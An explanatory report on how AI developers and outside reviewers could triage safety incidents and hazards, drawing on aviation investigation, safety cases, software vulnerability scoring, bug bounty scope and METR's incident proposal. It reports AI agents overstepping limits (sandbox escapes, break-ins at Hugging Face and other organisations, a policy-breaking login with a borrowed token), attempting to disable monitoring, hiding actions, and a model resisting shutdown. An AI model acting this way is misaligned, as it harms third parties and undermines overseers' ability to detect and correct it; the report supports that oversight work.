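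According to the precursor argument, serious accidents often have the same causes as earlier, minor events. Minor events are more common, and they usually leave the witnesses alive and the equipment intact. Investigators who study them can therefore find a cause before it kills anyone, which they cannot do if they wait for serious accidents.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is a government agency that investigates aviation, rail and marine accidents. Its *Investigation prioritisation* states that there is often more to learn from serious incidents and patterns of incidents. In aviation, a "serious incident" is an event that nearly became an accident, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the phrase for events that have done harm. *Monitoring Emerging Risks Through the Analysis of Data* describes how the bureau regularly looks for trends in all reported occurrences, hoping to find risks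 before they have "dire consequences".

But most minor events don't lead to anything worse, and it is hard to tell from a single event which accident it might foreshadow. The precursor argument therefore supports recording every event and searching the records for patterns, but it doesn't require an inquiry into each one. Even the search needs some judgment about individual cases, because a count of events shows how common they are, not how dangerous. The ATSB makes this point in *Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2021), a set of slides whose title refers to a way of rating each event's risk. If an AI agent tried to disable its own monitoring once in a year, the attempt would barely show in a chart of monthly totals.

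A published threshold may also discourage honest reporting. If developers classify their own incidents, and a "serious" classification brings deadlines, an investigation and perhaps bad publicity, developers can use the threshold to work out how to describe an incident so as to avoid all three. Some serious incidents will then be reported as minor or not at all. The incentive is clear, but its effect on AI developers is uncertain. NIST warns that people can game measurements of risk, but this is a general point about metrics and only weak evidence about reporting thresholds.

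A secret reporting threshold would probably be worse than a public one, because people reporting honestly wouldn't know what to submit and outsiders couldn't check whether anyone had applied it. Regulators could instead require developers to report far more incidents than anyone will investigate, and have auditors examine some of the entries labeled minor. A developer could still label a serious incident minor, but omitting it would violate the reporting requirement.

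Finally, reviewers depend on people to report hazards, and those people may stop if nothing seems to happen. If they do, a team that ignores minor reports will eventually miss some serious ones too. This risk is plausible, and it is a reason to reply to people who report hazards, even when the team doesn't investigate. An investigation she never heard about would not encourage the engineer who reported the borrowed token. She might be encouraged if the team wrote to her that it had found three similar complaints and would open an inquiry if it received another. This would have to be true, and she would soon stop trusting a company that sent her the same message every year.

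These objections justify a little work on every hazard: recording it, looking at it briefly, giving an answer, and randomly checking the hazards that reviewers set aside. None of them shows that every hazard needs a full investigation. But the first shows that reviewers need a better reason to set a hazard aside than that it looked minor, and engineers who write safety cases have worked out what such a reason might be.

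### How safety cases treat doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The argument breaks a top claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", into smaller and smaller claims until tests or other evidence can support each one.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict version of the method called Assurance 2.0, written mainly for traditional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants. In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of the argument. Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top one, count as unsupported, so one unresolved doubt leaves the whole case incomplete.

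The people who write a safety case can refute a defeater with evidence, concede it and change the argument or the system, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. To accept it, they must show that the risk falls below a threshold for concern, taking together how likely they are to be wrong in setting the doubt aside and the worst that could happen if they are.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts into four levels:

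- **Significant:** a single doubt exceeds the threshold, so the authors must remove it or reduce its risk.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- **Manageable:** a whole group of minor doubts stays below the threshold, given how many there are.
- **Negligible:** the doubts are trivial even in large numbers.

In the finished case, only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain.

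Bloomfield and Rushby take one example of a minor doubt from static analysis, in which a tool checks a program's code without running it. The tool may fail to prove that certain lines are free of a particular error, so an engineer checks those lines by eye and may make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby put the limit for this sort of doubt informally: "10 might be OK, but not 100." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer wrongly clears one line in 1,000, that the worst result is a brief loss of service, and that the team will tolerate a 5% chance of this. With ten lines to check, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1%, and the team can accept the doubt and write down why. With 100 lines, the chance is almost 10%, so the team must check more carefully or rewrite some of the code.

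*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a doubt that a developer could not accept. It applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about the misuse of an advanced AI model for cyberattacks. The developer claims that it could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. The doubt is that detection would take much longer than a day, because novel attacks that didn't use AI have gone undetected for many weeks.

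To accept this doubt, the developer would have to estimate the worst damage an undetected attack could do. It can't, because nobody yet knows what the attack would be. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't predict such attacks or test the model for them. Barrett and colleagues call this a conundrum and suspect that it applies to advanced AI more generally. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test, the doubt has to stay open, and the top claim unsupported, until the developer changes something, such as by reducing the model's ability to carry out novel attacks and then collecting new evidence. Barrett and colleagues also suggest relying more on resilience, which would mean arguing that people could withstand an attack nobody had foreseen.

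The engineer can estimate the most harm a mistake in the code could do, but the developer can't do the same for the attack. AI reviewers could use this distinction. A reviewer has good grounds for deferring a hazard if she can say what the worst outcome would be and why it is tolerable. If she can't, calling the hazard "minor" is only a guess. For the borrowed token, the worst outcome depends largely on what the token gives access to, which someone could probably look up in a few minutes.

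Small doubts about the components of a safety case add up. The part of the safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied has seven components, all of which must hold. If the components are independent and equally reliable, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence that all seven hold, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The figure is only a rough guide. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this calculation for general use, and they propose a new method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025).

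The number of doubts a team has resolved is also a poor guide to safety. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an older measure under which a team that has resolved eight doubts out of ten scores 8|10. The team can improve its score by raising trivial doubts and answering them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" doubts and recommends that authors record their reasons, their assumptions and the possible impact for each doubt. The written reasons matter most when someone dismisses a doubt, because reviewers can then check them. Similarly, a company that has closed 98% of its safety complaints may have left all the serious ones open.

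Assurance 2.0 requires a decision about every identified doubt, though some decisions can take less work than others. This requirement is harder to apply to incident reviews. People writing a safety case can usually hold back the system until they have finished, but a system under incident review is often already in use, so people remain exposed while a hazard goes unexamined. Barrett and colleagues accept that order matters for this reason, and propose a scoring method for deciding which doubts to tackle first.

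The other difficulty is that the requirement covers only doubts that somebody raises, and developers have a motive not to look too hard for problems. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to search for flaws as well. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because the reviewers, unlike the developers, weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

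### Aviation's middle position

Reviewers can look at every case but vary the depth, which is a middle position between investigating everything fully and not investigating some cases at all. England's National Health Service has moved towards varying the depth, after years of requiring an investigation of every serious incident. Aviation has two versions of this approach.

The American version is stricter about which cases investigators must take. The U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations* requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate "each accident involving civil aircraft". Another section lets the board decide how detailed each investigation should be. If a light aircraft crashes on a grass strip, the board must still establish the facts and the probable cause, but it can do so with much less work than for an airliner. The duty to investigate doesn't extend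 to near misses, which are often the precursors investigators most want to study.

Australia's version gives investigators more choice. In Australian Aviation's *‘We have to get it right’* (2025), Angus Mitchell of the ATSB puts the number of notifications at about 18,000 a year across aviation, rail and shipping. Staff sort these into about 9,000 separate occurrences and then decide which to investigate. Owners, operators and crews must report accidents and serious incidents even though the bureau won't investigate them all, because it also uses the reports for research. The ATSB's *Occurrence investigation levels* sets out four levels of investigation:

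- **Short:** investigators interview the people involved, collect documents and pictures, and examine only the actions and conditions directly related to a common type of event.
- **Defined:** they also study recorded flight data, similar events and the relevant safety controls, and look for underlying causes.
- **Systemic:** they examine the organisations behind those controls, which may include the operator, the regulator and the bodies that set standards.
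- **Major:** they respond to a significant accident, potentially with many casualties, and may need extra government money.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) chooses cases partly by type of flight. According to its *Aviation safety investigation in Australia*, passenger and medical flights come first, and small drones and uncrewed balloons come last. The bureau tries to investigate every fatal accident involving a powered aircraft on the Australian register, depending on its resources and what it might learn. It does not investigate most sport aviation. It also considers the risks of not investigating, including whether anyone else is likely to do a credible job. AI reviewers could ask whether anyone else is likely to credibly examine each hazard they defer.

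An American accident always gets an investigation of some kind, while a minor Australian occurrence may get only a record and a decision. The American rule is closer to the middle position, but the Australian one is easier to apply where reports far outnumber investigators, and it at least ensures that someone considers each case.

Neither rule guarantees that an investigation will be good. In 2009 a small jet ditched in the sea near Norfolk Island, and the ATSB investigated. An Australian Senate committee later criticised the investigation and recommended changes, and the bureau asked the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2014) to review its methods. The investigation would still have satisfied any rule that only requires investigators to examine a case.

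### Where the comparison with AI fails

The first difference is the number of incidents. The ATSB sorts about 9,000 occurrences a year for a whole country, while by September 2026 a few AI companies and researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Spending an hour on each of 30,000 incidents would occupy about 17 people for a year. A large AI developer could employ that many people. At the same rate, two outside reviewers working for three weeks, as in the recent test of OpenAI's monitoring system, could cover fewer than 1% of the incidents.

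AI incidents are also less independent of one another than air accidents. If one model tries to escape from the same test environment 3,000 times, the attempts probably share a cause, and 3,000 short investigations would mostly repeat one another. Reviewers would do better to study a few attempts in depth. They may also be able to run the model again in the same situation, which aviation investigators can't do with a crew after a crash. In these respects, AI reviewers need the "some look at every case" rule less than aviation investigators do.

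However, a trivial AI incident can be more misleading than a trivial aviation incident, because every copy of a model has the same flaw. An error that is harmless in one customer's test suite may be dangerous in a hospital's records. The ATSB can give priority to flights that carry passengers, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent category, because people use the same model for test suites and hospital records.

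Air accidents are hard to miss because they tend to leave wreckage and the law requires the owner, operator or crew to report them. An AI incident may leave only a few lines in a log, and the agent's summary may omit it. A duty to investigate "each accident" works in aviation because people can more or less count the accidents. A similar duty for AI would cover only the incidents that somebody had noticed.

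The ATSB is also independent of the airlines and regulators it examines, and its job is not to assign blame. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own incidents and usually decide how deeply to investigate them. Unlike the ATSB, a developer has a product to protect when it decides that an incident involving its own agent needs only a short investigation, so outsiders have more reason to ask for its written reasons.

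## How are triage rules set, and do they pick the right cases?

When a developer decides that an incident needs only a short investigation, it is applying a triage rule, even if the rule is unwritten. Most written rules take one of four forms. Reviewers may examine everything above a set severity, rank hazards by a score that combines severity with likelihood, answer a fixed set of questions that leads to a decision, or keep a list of what they accept and reject.

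Software security teams have checked some triage rules against what attackers later did, and one very common rule did badly. Nobody appears to have published a similar check for AI hazards, so AI reviewers must choose their rules mostly by argument and analogy.

### Severity thresholds

A team using a severity threshold first defines several grades of harm. A screener then grades each reported hazard, and reviewers examine every hazard at or above a chosen grade. California's definition of a catastrophic risk is one such threshold.

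Software security teams usually grade vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst records details such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how badly a successful attack would expose or damage data. A formula turns these answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". A common policy is to fix everything that scores 7.0 or above first.

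A threshold is easy to audit. If the policy is to examine every hazard graded 7 or higher, an auditor can pull the list and count any that weren't examined. But a threshold doesn't account for how many hours the team has. A team with 60 hazards above the threshold and time for 20 investigations needs another rule to choose among the 60. It could raise the threshold in busy months, but then it would skip hazards that it would have examined in a quieter month.

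A threshold also works poorly when many cases get the same grade. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses large language models to classify reported AI incidents because there are too many for people to read carefully. The models occasionally invent details, and their ratings can cluster in a narrow part of the scale. Suppose a model rates 900 of 1,000 incidents a 3 on a five-point scale. A threshold of 3 would give reviewers at least 900 cases and a threshold of 4 would give them at most 100, so they couldn't use the threshold to select, say, 300.

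Automated grading can also rely on the wrong signal. Zhao and colleagues describe recent attempts to predict the severity of software bugs with language models, sometimes by looking for urgent wording in the report. Such wording may well be informative, since people who have just lost their data tend to sound upset. But grading by urgency could also rank a customer who is furious about a slow reply above a researcher who calmly describes a way to disable an agent's monitoring.

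### Scores that multiply severity by likelihood

A threshold based on severity alone leaves out how likely the harm is. Many organisations therefore grade severity and likelihood separately, often from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and examine the hazards with the highest products first.

In a hypothetical example, hazard A has a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1, which multiply to a score of 5. Hazard B has a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3, so it scores 6 and goes first.

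Suppose the grades stand for these quantities: A would cause 1,000,000 units of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening, while B would cause 100 units and has a 10% chance. The expected harm, which is harm multiplied by probability, is 1,000 units for A and 10 for B, so A should go first.

The order changes again if the team considers its own time. Suppose a proper investigation of A takes 200 reviewer-hours, an investigation of B takes one hour, and each would prevent all the expected harm from its case. The team then prevents 5 units of harm per hour on A and 10 per hour on B.

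| Way of ranking | Hazard A | Hazard B | Examined first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity grade × likelihood grade | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| Expected harm | 1,000,000 × 0.1% = 1,000 | 100 × 10% = 10 | A |
| Expected harm averted per hour | 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | B |

B comes first in two of the three rows, but for unrelated reasons. In the top row, B leads only because of how the grades work. Each step up a scale stands for a large multiple of the step below, so grades behave more like logarithms than amounts, and multiplying the underlying quantities corresponds to adding their grades. Adding the grades gives 6 for A and 5 for B, which matches their order by expected harm. This is still approximate, because one step of likelihood here is a factor of ten, while a step of severity averages a factor of about 22.

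A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood in which each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

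Cox's most damaging result is that following a risk matrix can be worse than choosing at random when hazards' severity falls as their likelihood rises. Suppose a matrix scores severity and likelihood from 0 to 1, and rates a hazard "low" if both scores are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. If the two scores always add up to 0.75, a hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 is rated "medium", and its expected harm (severity times likelihood) is 0.065. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both is rated "low", although its expected harm is about 0.14. Every "medium" hazard in this example has a lower expected harm than every "low" one.

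AI hazards may well follow this pattern. Developers see many small failures, such as an agent editing the wrong file, while the failures they fear most are rare or have never happened. A and B are one such pair.

A team can avoid the matrix by estimating the quantities directly, but for AI hazards it often has little evidence to base the estimates on. If the true chance of A is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, its expected harm drops to 10 units, the same as B's. Developers can measure some rates, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5's attempts to escape its sandbox. But a rate from a test that the model could complete only by escaping is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would try to escape.

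Ranking by harm averted per hour, the rule in the last row of the table, can also pick the wrong case. Suppose the team has 200 hours left. If it starts with B because B averts more harm per hour, it has 199 hours left and cannot finish A, so it averts 10 units instead of the 1,000 it could have averted with A. The rule works well when there are enough small cases to fill the time. With 200 hazards like B, the team could avert 2,000 units in the same 200 hours. With fewer than 100, it should investigate A.

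If the team has 201 hours, it can investigate both hazards, and the order hardly matters. The choice matters much more when the team has to drop one, and for a single pair like this one, starting with the gravest hazard gives the right answer. The team may also be able to split A's investigation. If it could check in two hours whether the 0.1% is roughly right, that would probably be the best use of its time.

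### Decision trees

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed another approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). They objected to the arithmetic in CVSS, which turns ordered labels into numbers and calculates with them. In SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions about a vulnerability, and each combination of answers leads to a decision rather than a score.

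The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a version with four questions:

1. Has anyone exploited the flaw? The answer is "none", "public proof of concept" (someone has published a working method) or "active".
2. Could an attacker automate the attack? The answer is yes or no.
3. Would a successful attack give the attacker partial or total control of the affected software?
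4. How badly would an attack affect the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being? The answer is low, medium or high.

The answers can combine in 36 ways (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), and the people who set up the tree assigned one of four decisions to each. "Track" means staff can fix the flaw on the usual schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means supervisors should get involved and staff should fix the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means senior leaders should get involved and staff should fix it as soon as possible. A flaw gets "Track" if nobody has exploited it and the other three answers are the mildest possible, and "Act" if attackers are already exploiting it and the other answers are the worst possible.

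SSVC is "stakeholder-specific" because it gives different decision trees to a software maker and a hospital that runs the software, since they face different decisions about the same flaw. The mildest decision in both trees is "defer", so a deferral is an explicit outcome that someone can look up later.

For an auditor, the main advantage of a tree over a score is that it shows the reason for a decision. A score of 6 might mean a mild, likely harm or a severe, unlikely one. With a tree, the auditor can see which answer led to a deferral and ask for the evidence behind it. The tree's designers can also make one answer decisive, so that, for example, an active attack on a hospital never leads to a deferral, even if the other answers are mild.

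A decision tree doesn't rank the cases within a category. If 80 hazards get "Act" and the team can handle 30, it still has to choose which 30, as it would with a threshold. Trees also depend on the judgment of whoever assigned a decision to each branch, and a mistake in one branch affects every case that reaches it.

AI reviewers would have to adapt CISA's questions, because the first two assume an attacker and there wasn't one in the case of the borrowed access token. A decision tree for such cases might start with whether the agent has done this outside a test, whether other customers' agents could do it too, what the agent could access, and whether it hid what it did.

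For the token, a screener could answer the first three questions within an hour or so but might not know the answer to the fourth. A good AI triage tree would therefore need an "unknown" branch that leads to further investigation. If screeners had to treat "unknown" as "no", the tree would defer the cases in which the agent had best hidden its actions.

### How the rules perform on software flaws

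Security researchers can test a triage rule because they can find out later which vulnerabilities attackers used. They apply the rule to a list of known vulnerabilities, wait, and calculate three figures:

- **Effort** is the share of all the vulnerabilities that the rule selects for fixing.
- **Coverage** is the share of the exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selected. Statisticians call this recall.
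- **Efficiency** is the share of the selected vulnerabilities that attackers in fact exploited.

A team can always get full coverage by fixing everything, so coverage means little without the other two.

The main alternative to CVSS in these tests is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, a machine-learning model trained on records of real attacks and on features of each vulnerability, such as whether anyone had published code to exploit it. The records showed attacks on only 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities (6.4%), so a rule that could pick these out would save a lot of work.

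FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes both CVSS and EPSS. Its online guide *The EPSS Model* compares the two using attacks recorded in October 2023.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

These figures imply that attackers exploited about 276 out of 10,000 vulnerabilities that month. A team following the CVSS rule would fix 5,740 vulnerabilities, including 227 of the 276 that were exploited. A team following the EPSS rule would fix about 270, including 175 of the exploited ones.

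The CVSS rule was only a little better than chance. It selected 57.4% of the list and caught about 1.4 times as many exploited flaws as a random selection of that size would. The EPSS rule caught more than 20 times as many as a random selection of its own size. However, the EPSS rule missed 101 exploited flaws, while the CVSS rule missed only 49. To catch the extra 52, the CVSS team fixed about 5,470 more vulnerabilities, or roughly 105 for each additional catch. That would be a poor use of time for an ordinary company. It might be worthwhile for the operator of a nuclear plant, although the operator would do better to lower its EPSS threshold than to go back to CVSS.

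The comparison is somewhat unfair to CVSS, whose base score measures how bad an attack would be and was never meant to predict whether one would happen. EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, but not how much damage it would do, so a likely attack on a photo gallery can outrank a less likely one on a hospital's drug pumps. The outcome data are also incomplete, because they come from sensors that detect known kinds of attack. If attackers exploit a flaw quietly against a few targets, the flaw may be counted as unexploited, and a rule that ignores it will appear to have been right.

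These results are still evidence that how serious a hazard sounds is a poor guide to where harm will occur, but they don't show that severity is useless. A team that wants to reduce harm needs both numbers, and the tests show how much worse it does with only one.

### Why there is no such test for AI hazards

To run a similar test on AI hazards, researchers would need a shared list of hazards, a grade assigned to each one before anyone knew the outcome, and a record of what happened afterwards that didn't depend on the grade. AI reviewers have none of these, at least publicly.

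Security organisations keep a shared list of software vulnerabilities by giving each published one a CVE number that everyone uses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws, identifies only two CVE entries related to machine learning so far. Most AI flaws go to separate databases or company inboxes, whose categories don't translate easily into one another, so the same flaw can appear in three places with a different description in each.

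Outcomes are also harder to define. A software flaw is usually either exploited or not, but Longpre and colleagues note that AI models have no such clear states. A model may behave badly in only one run out of 70. Users of a hosted model often can't tell which version they are using, so a flaw may disappear after an update before anyone can confirm it. The harms that worry reviewers most, such as a catastrophic loss of control, have not happened, so no rule has a record of predicting them.

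Triage also tends to affect which outcomes get recorded. AI reviewers seldom learn the outcome of a hazard they graded as minor and never investigated, whereas sensors detect attacks on a software flaw whether or not anyone thought the flaw was important. A developer that looked only at its own completed investigations would conclude that its triage rule had missed almost nothing.

MIT has run a pilot study comparing language models' ratings of AI incidents with those of human experts. The comparison helps in deciding whether to trust a model to sort incidents, but it only measures agreement. A model that agrees perfectly with the experts will share any mistakes they make about which incidents matter.

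A screener's early grade may understate a grave hazard, but it can also be too high. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, collects cases that looked worse at first than they did later. In one, a model working on maths problems appeared to resist being shut down. Closer study showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or obey an instruction to allow the shutdown, and it stopped resisting when researchers made clear which came first. In another, Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only one tool when that tool was corrupted. This could have been deliberate deception, but the behaviour stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

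The post also describes a case in which Gemini models recognised that a test was meant to detect a particular misaligned action and deliberately took it. A screener who saw only the action would probably give it the highest grade.

These examples suggest that grades for deception are especially unreliable, because they depend on what the model was trying to do, which is rarely clear from a first report. Confusion can still cause harm. If an agent at a power station ignores a shutdown instruction, it keeps running whether it was confused or deceptive. But confusion and deception need different remedies and aren't equally likely to appear elsewhere.

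Developers could run two more modest tests now. They could take several hundred past hazards, investigate a random sample from each original grade, and count how many grades changed. Or they could check whether behaviour that a screener called minor appeared in more customers' logs over the next 90 days. Neither test would reveal much about catastrophes, but each would show whether a rule did better than chance on the ordinary cases that make up most of the work.

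### What company bug programmes accept

The fourth kind of rule is a list of what is in or out of scope, which applies before anyone grades anything. Companies use these lists in their bug programmes, where outsiders report flaws, often for a reward.

Google's programme for AI products covers attacks on privacy and security, and flaws specific to AI. Examples include the extraction of a model's weights and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in the programme. It directs complaints about harmful content to separate channels.

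Microsoft has made a similar distinction in its bounty rules for Copilot, its AI assistant. The rules have covered attacks that harm another user, for instance by making the assistant leak that person's data. They have excluded prompt injections whose results only the attacker sees, and answers that are merely wrong or offensive.

There is a reasonable case for these exclusions. A company that pays for reports needs to verify them, and a security engineer can reproduce and fix a data leak. An offensive answer may not recur, and fixing the problem usually requires more training rather than a patch. If Microsoft paid for every wrong answer from Copilot, nearly all the reports it received would be about wrong answers.

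But the exclusions leave a gap. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and sorted what each accepts into vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards. Four belong to AI developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). Three of these accept vulnerabilities and the fourth accepts safety incidents, but none lists hazards. Only five of the other eight systems do, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's. Anthropic also has a separate, invitation-only bounty for flaws in its models' safety.

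The borrowed token falls into this gap. No attacker was involved, so it probably isn't a vulnerability, and nobody was hurt, so it may not be a safety incident either. A sensible screener might still accept the report, but the published rules give the engineer no reason to expect that. Some developers have no rules at all. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Piao, Li and Woods, who found that many AI vendors lack a clearly defined channel for reports and that others accept only narrow categories of security flaw.

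A list can also exclude whole systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased research prototype, according to The Decoder, so a review limited to released products would have missed it. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR criticizes the usual practice of assessing a single model when it goes on sale and says that, for risks from misaligned AI, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising. Company-wide assessments would include internal models by default, but they would also give reviewers more to choose from.

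A scope list takes the least work to apply of the four kinds of rule, and is probably the most dangerous to get wrong. If the list wrongly excludes a hazard, there may be no log entry for a later search to find, whereas a hazard graded too low stays in the log.

### The intake questions in FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI partly to close this gap. Anyone can use the form to report any AI flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident. The reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

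1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions sort the report into one of four types. If harm has occurred, the report is a security incident when an attacker could use the flaw and a real-world incident when not. If no harm has occurred, it is a vulnerability when an attacker could use the flaw and a hazard when not. The form then shows only the fields that suit the type. If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops the submission, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, and directs the reporter to specialised authorities.

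Six fields in the report are compulsory, and reporters with more time can fill in up to 30. They can then download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. Sending it to several developers matters because a flaw in one company's model often affects others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors.

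How the borrowed-token case is classified can depend heavily on wording. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. The agent broke a policy when it logged in, so the login was an incident by that definition. But the form's first question covers only harm, so the engineer would probably answer no. The second question is also hard to answer, because an attacker might be able to plant a token for the agent to find, though nobody did. The form accepts her report either way, but how she reads that question determines whether the report is classed as a hazard or a vulnerability, which may change who receives it.

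Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. Security researchers used early versions of the reporting form to report real flaws they had already found, and described where they got stuck. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted detail, since a developer may need to know the model, its version, the country, and whether the person used a website or another company's product. The 12 existing reporting systems reflect the same conflict. OpenAI's form for security researchers has 7 fields, while one run by MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, has 53.

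The consultation led to several changes that affect triage, including separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. Early versions of the form used a single scale. Academic researchers pointed out that some flaws, such as a model flattering its users or subtly misinforming them, look trivial for one person but severe across a society. A severity threshold based on single complaints would never catch such a flaw, because each complaint is minor.

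The recipients also stressed that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, because attackers may then use it within days. Of the 12 systems, only the forms from Google and CERT, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, collected this information. A reporter can provide it in seconds, and it can change which reports are reviewed first.

Experts in the consultation found the form usable after some revision. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the reports help developers pick better cases. FLARE-AI lets reporters rate severity but doesn't rank the reports, so each recipient still needs its own rule for what to examine first. Some may need that rule more than before, because sending each report to many places will increase the number each recipient gets. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports, with small changes to the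 prompt, could flood the system, and suggested software that matches reports by meaning.

### METR's proposal for misalignment incidents

METR proposes that companies log all their misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against what people intended, and investigate the most serious in depth. The proposal, published on July 28, 2026, as *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, starts from the developer's own records. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigations, or at least review them closely.

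Investigators could answer some of METR's questions, such as which models took part and whether several copies of a model colluded, from transcripts and interviews. Other questions, such as whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, need new experiments. According to The Decoder, METR also wants to know whether the behaviour appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably deal with the cause. To find the cause, investigators could use an AI classifier to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. METR also suggests ablation, a more demanding experiment in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

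A developer that adopts this proposal still has to decide which incidents are the most serious, though sometimes that is easy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days during the Hugging Face attack, and that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Any of the four kinds of rule would select such a case if it covered unreleased models. But OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and no triage rule could have helped until then.

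Outside investigators have so far concentrated on obvious cases like these. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's work with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, and its current investigation of incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems. All of these incidents affected real victims. They are a sensible place to start, but actual damage is an imperfect measure of an agent's propensity to break out, which is what METR wants to learn about. An agent that tried equally hard but was stopped by a better firewall would have the same propensity, and its attempt might appear in the log as a blocked connection.

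Here too, severity is hard to judge before an investigation, because nobody can tell from a blocked connection whether the agent would have gone further. A developer could first answer the questions that take less work for every logged incident, then run experiments on those where the agent had concealed something, copies of a model had worked together, or nobody could explain the behaviour. Some confused agents would get more attention than they deserved, as in the shutdown example, but a few extra runs with clearer instructions would often be enough to identify them.

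Logging every incident would also help researchers test triage rules. If developers recorded each incident's first grade, the rule that produced it and whatever they learned later, and investigated a random sample of the low-graded incidents, they would have much of the kind of data used to test CVSS and EPSS. After a year or two, researchers could calculate the effort, coverage and efficiency of a rule for AI incidents, at least for common incidents.

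## How much does a review miss when it cannot read everything?

An incident log contains only what somebody noticed. To find other incidents, reviewers have to search the raw records of what AI systems did, and there are usually far too many to read. The search's recall, meaning the share of serious cases it finds, is hard to measure because nobody knows how many the records contain.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. It missed one, which it came across while preparing files for outside investigators. It then searched about 3,400 times as many records as before.

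### Anthropic's search of its test records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text, usually without internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Staff identified three incidents within a day of starting. In each, a misconfigured test environment let Claude reach the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, so a triage rule that relied on complaints would have missed those incidents.

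Nobody could have read 141,006 transcripts in a day. A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a run, and the runs behind these incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic relied on an "agentic search", which roughly means that AI agents looked through the transcripts for suspicious ones.

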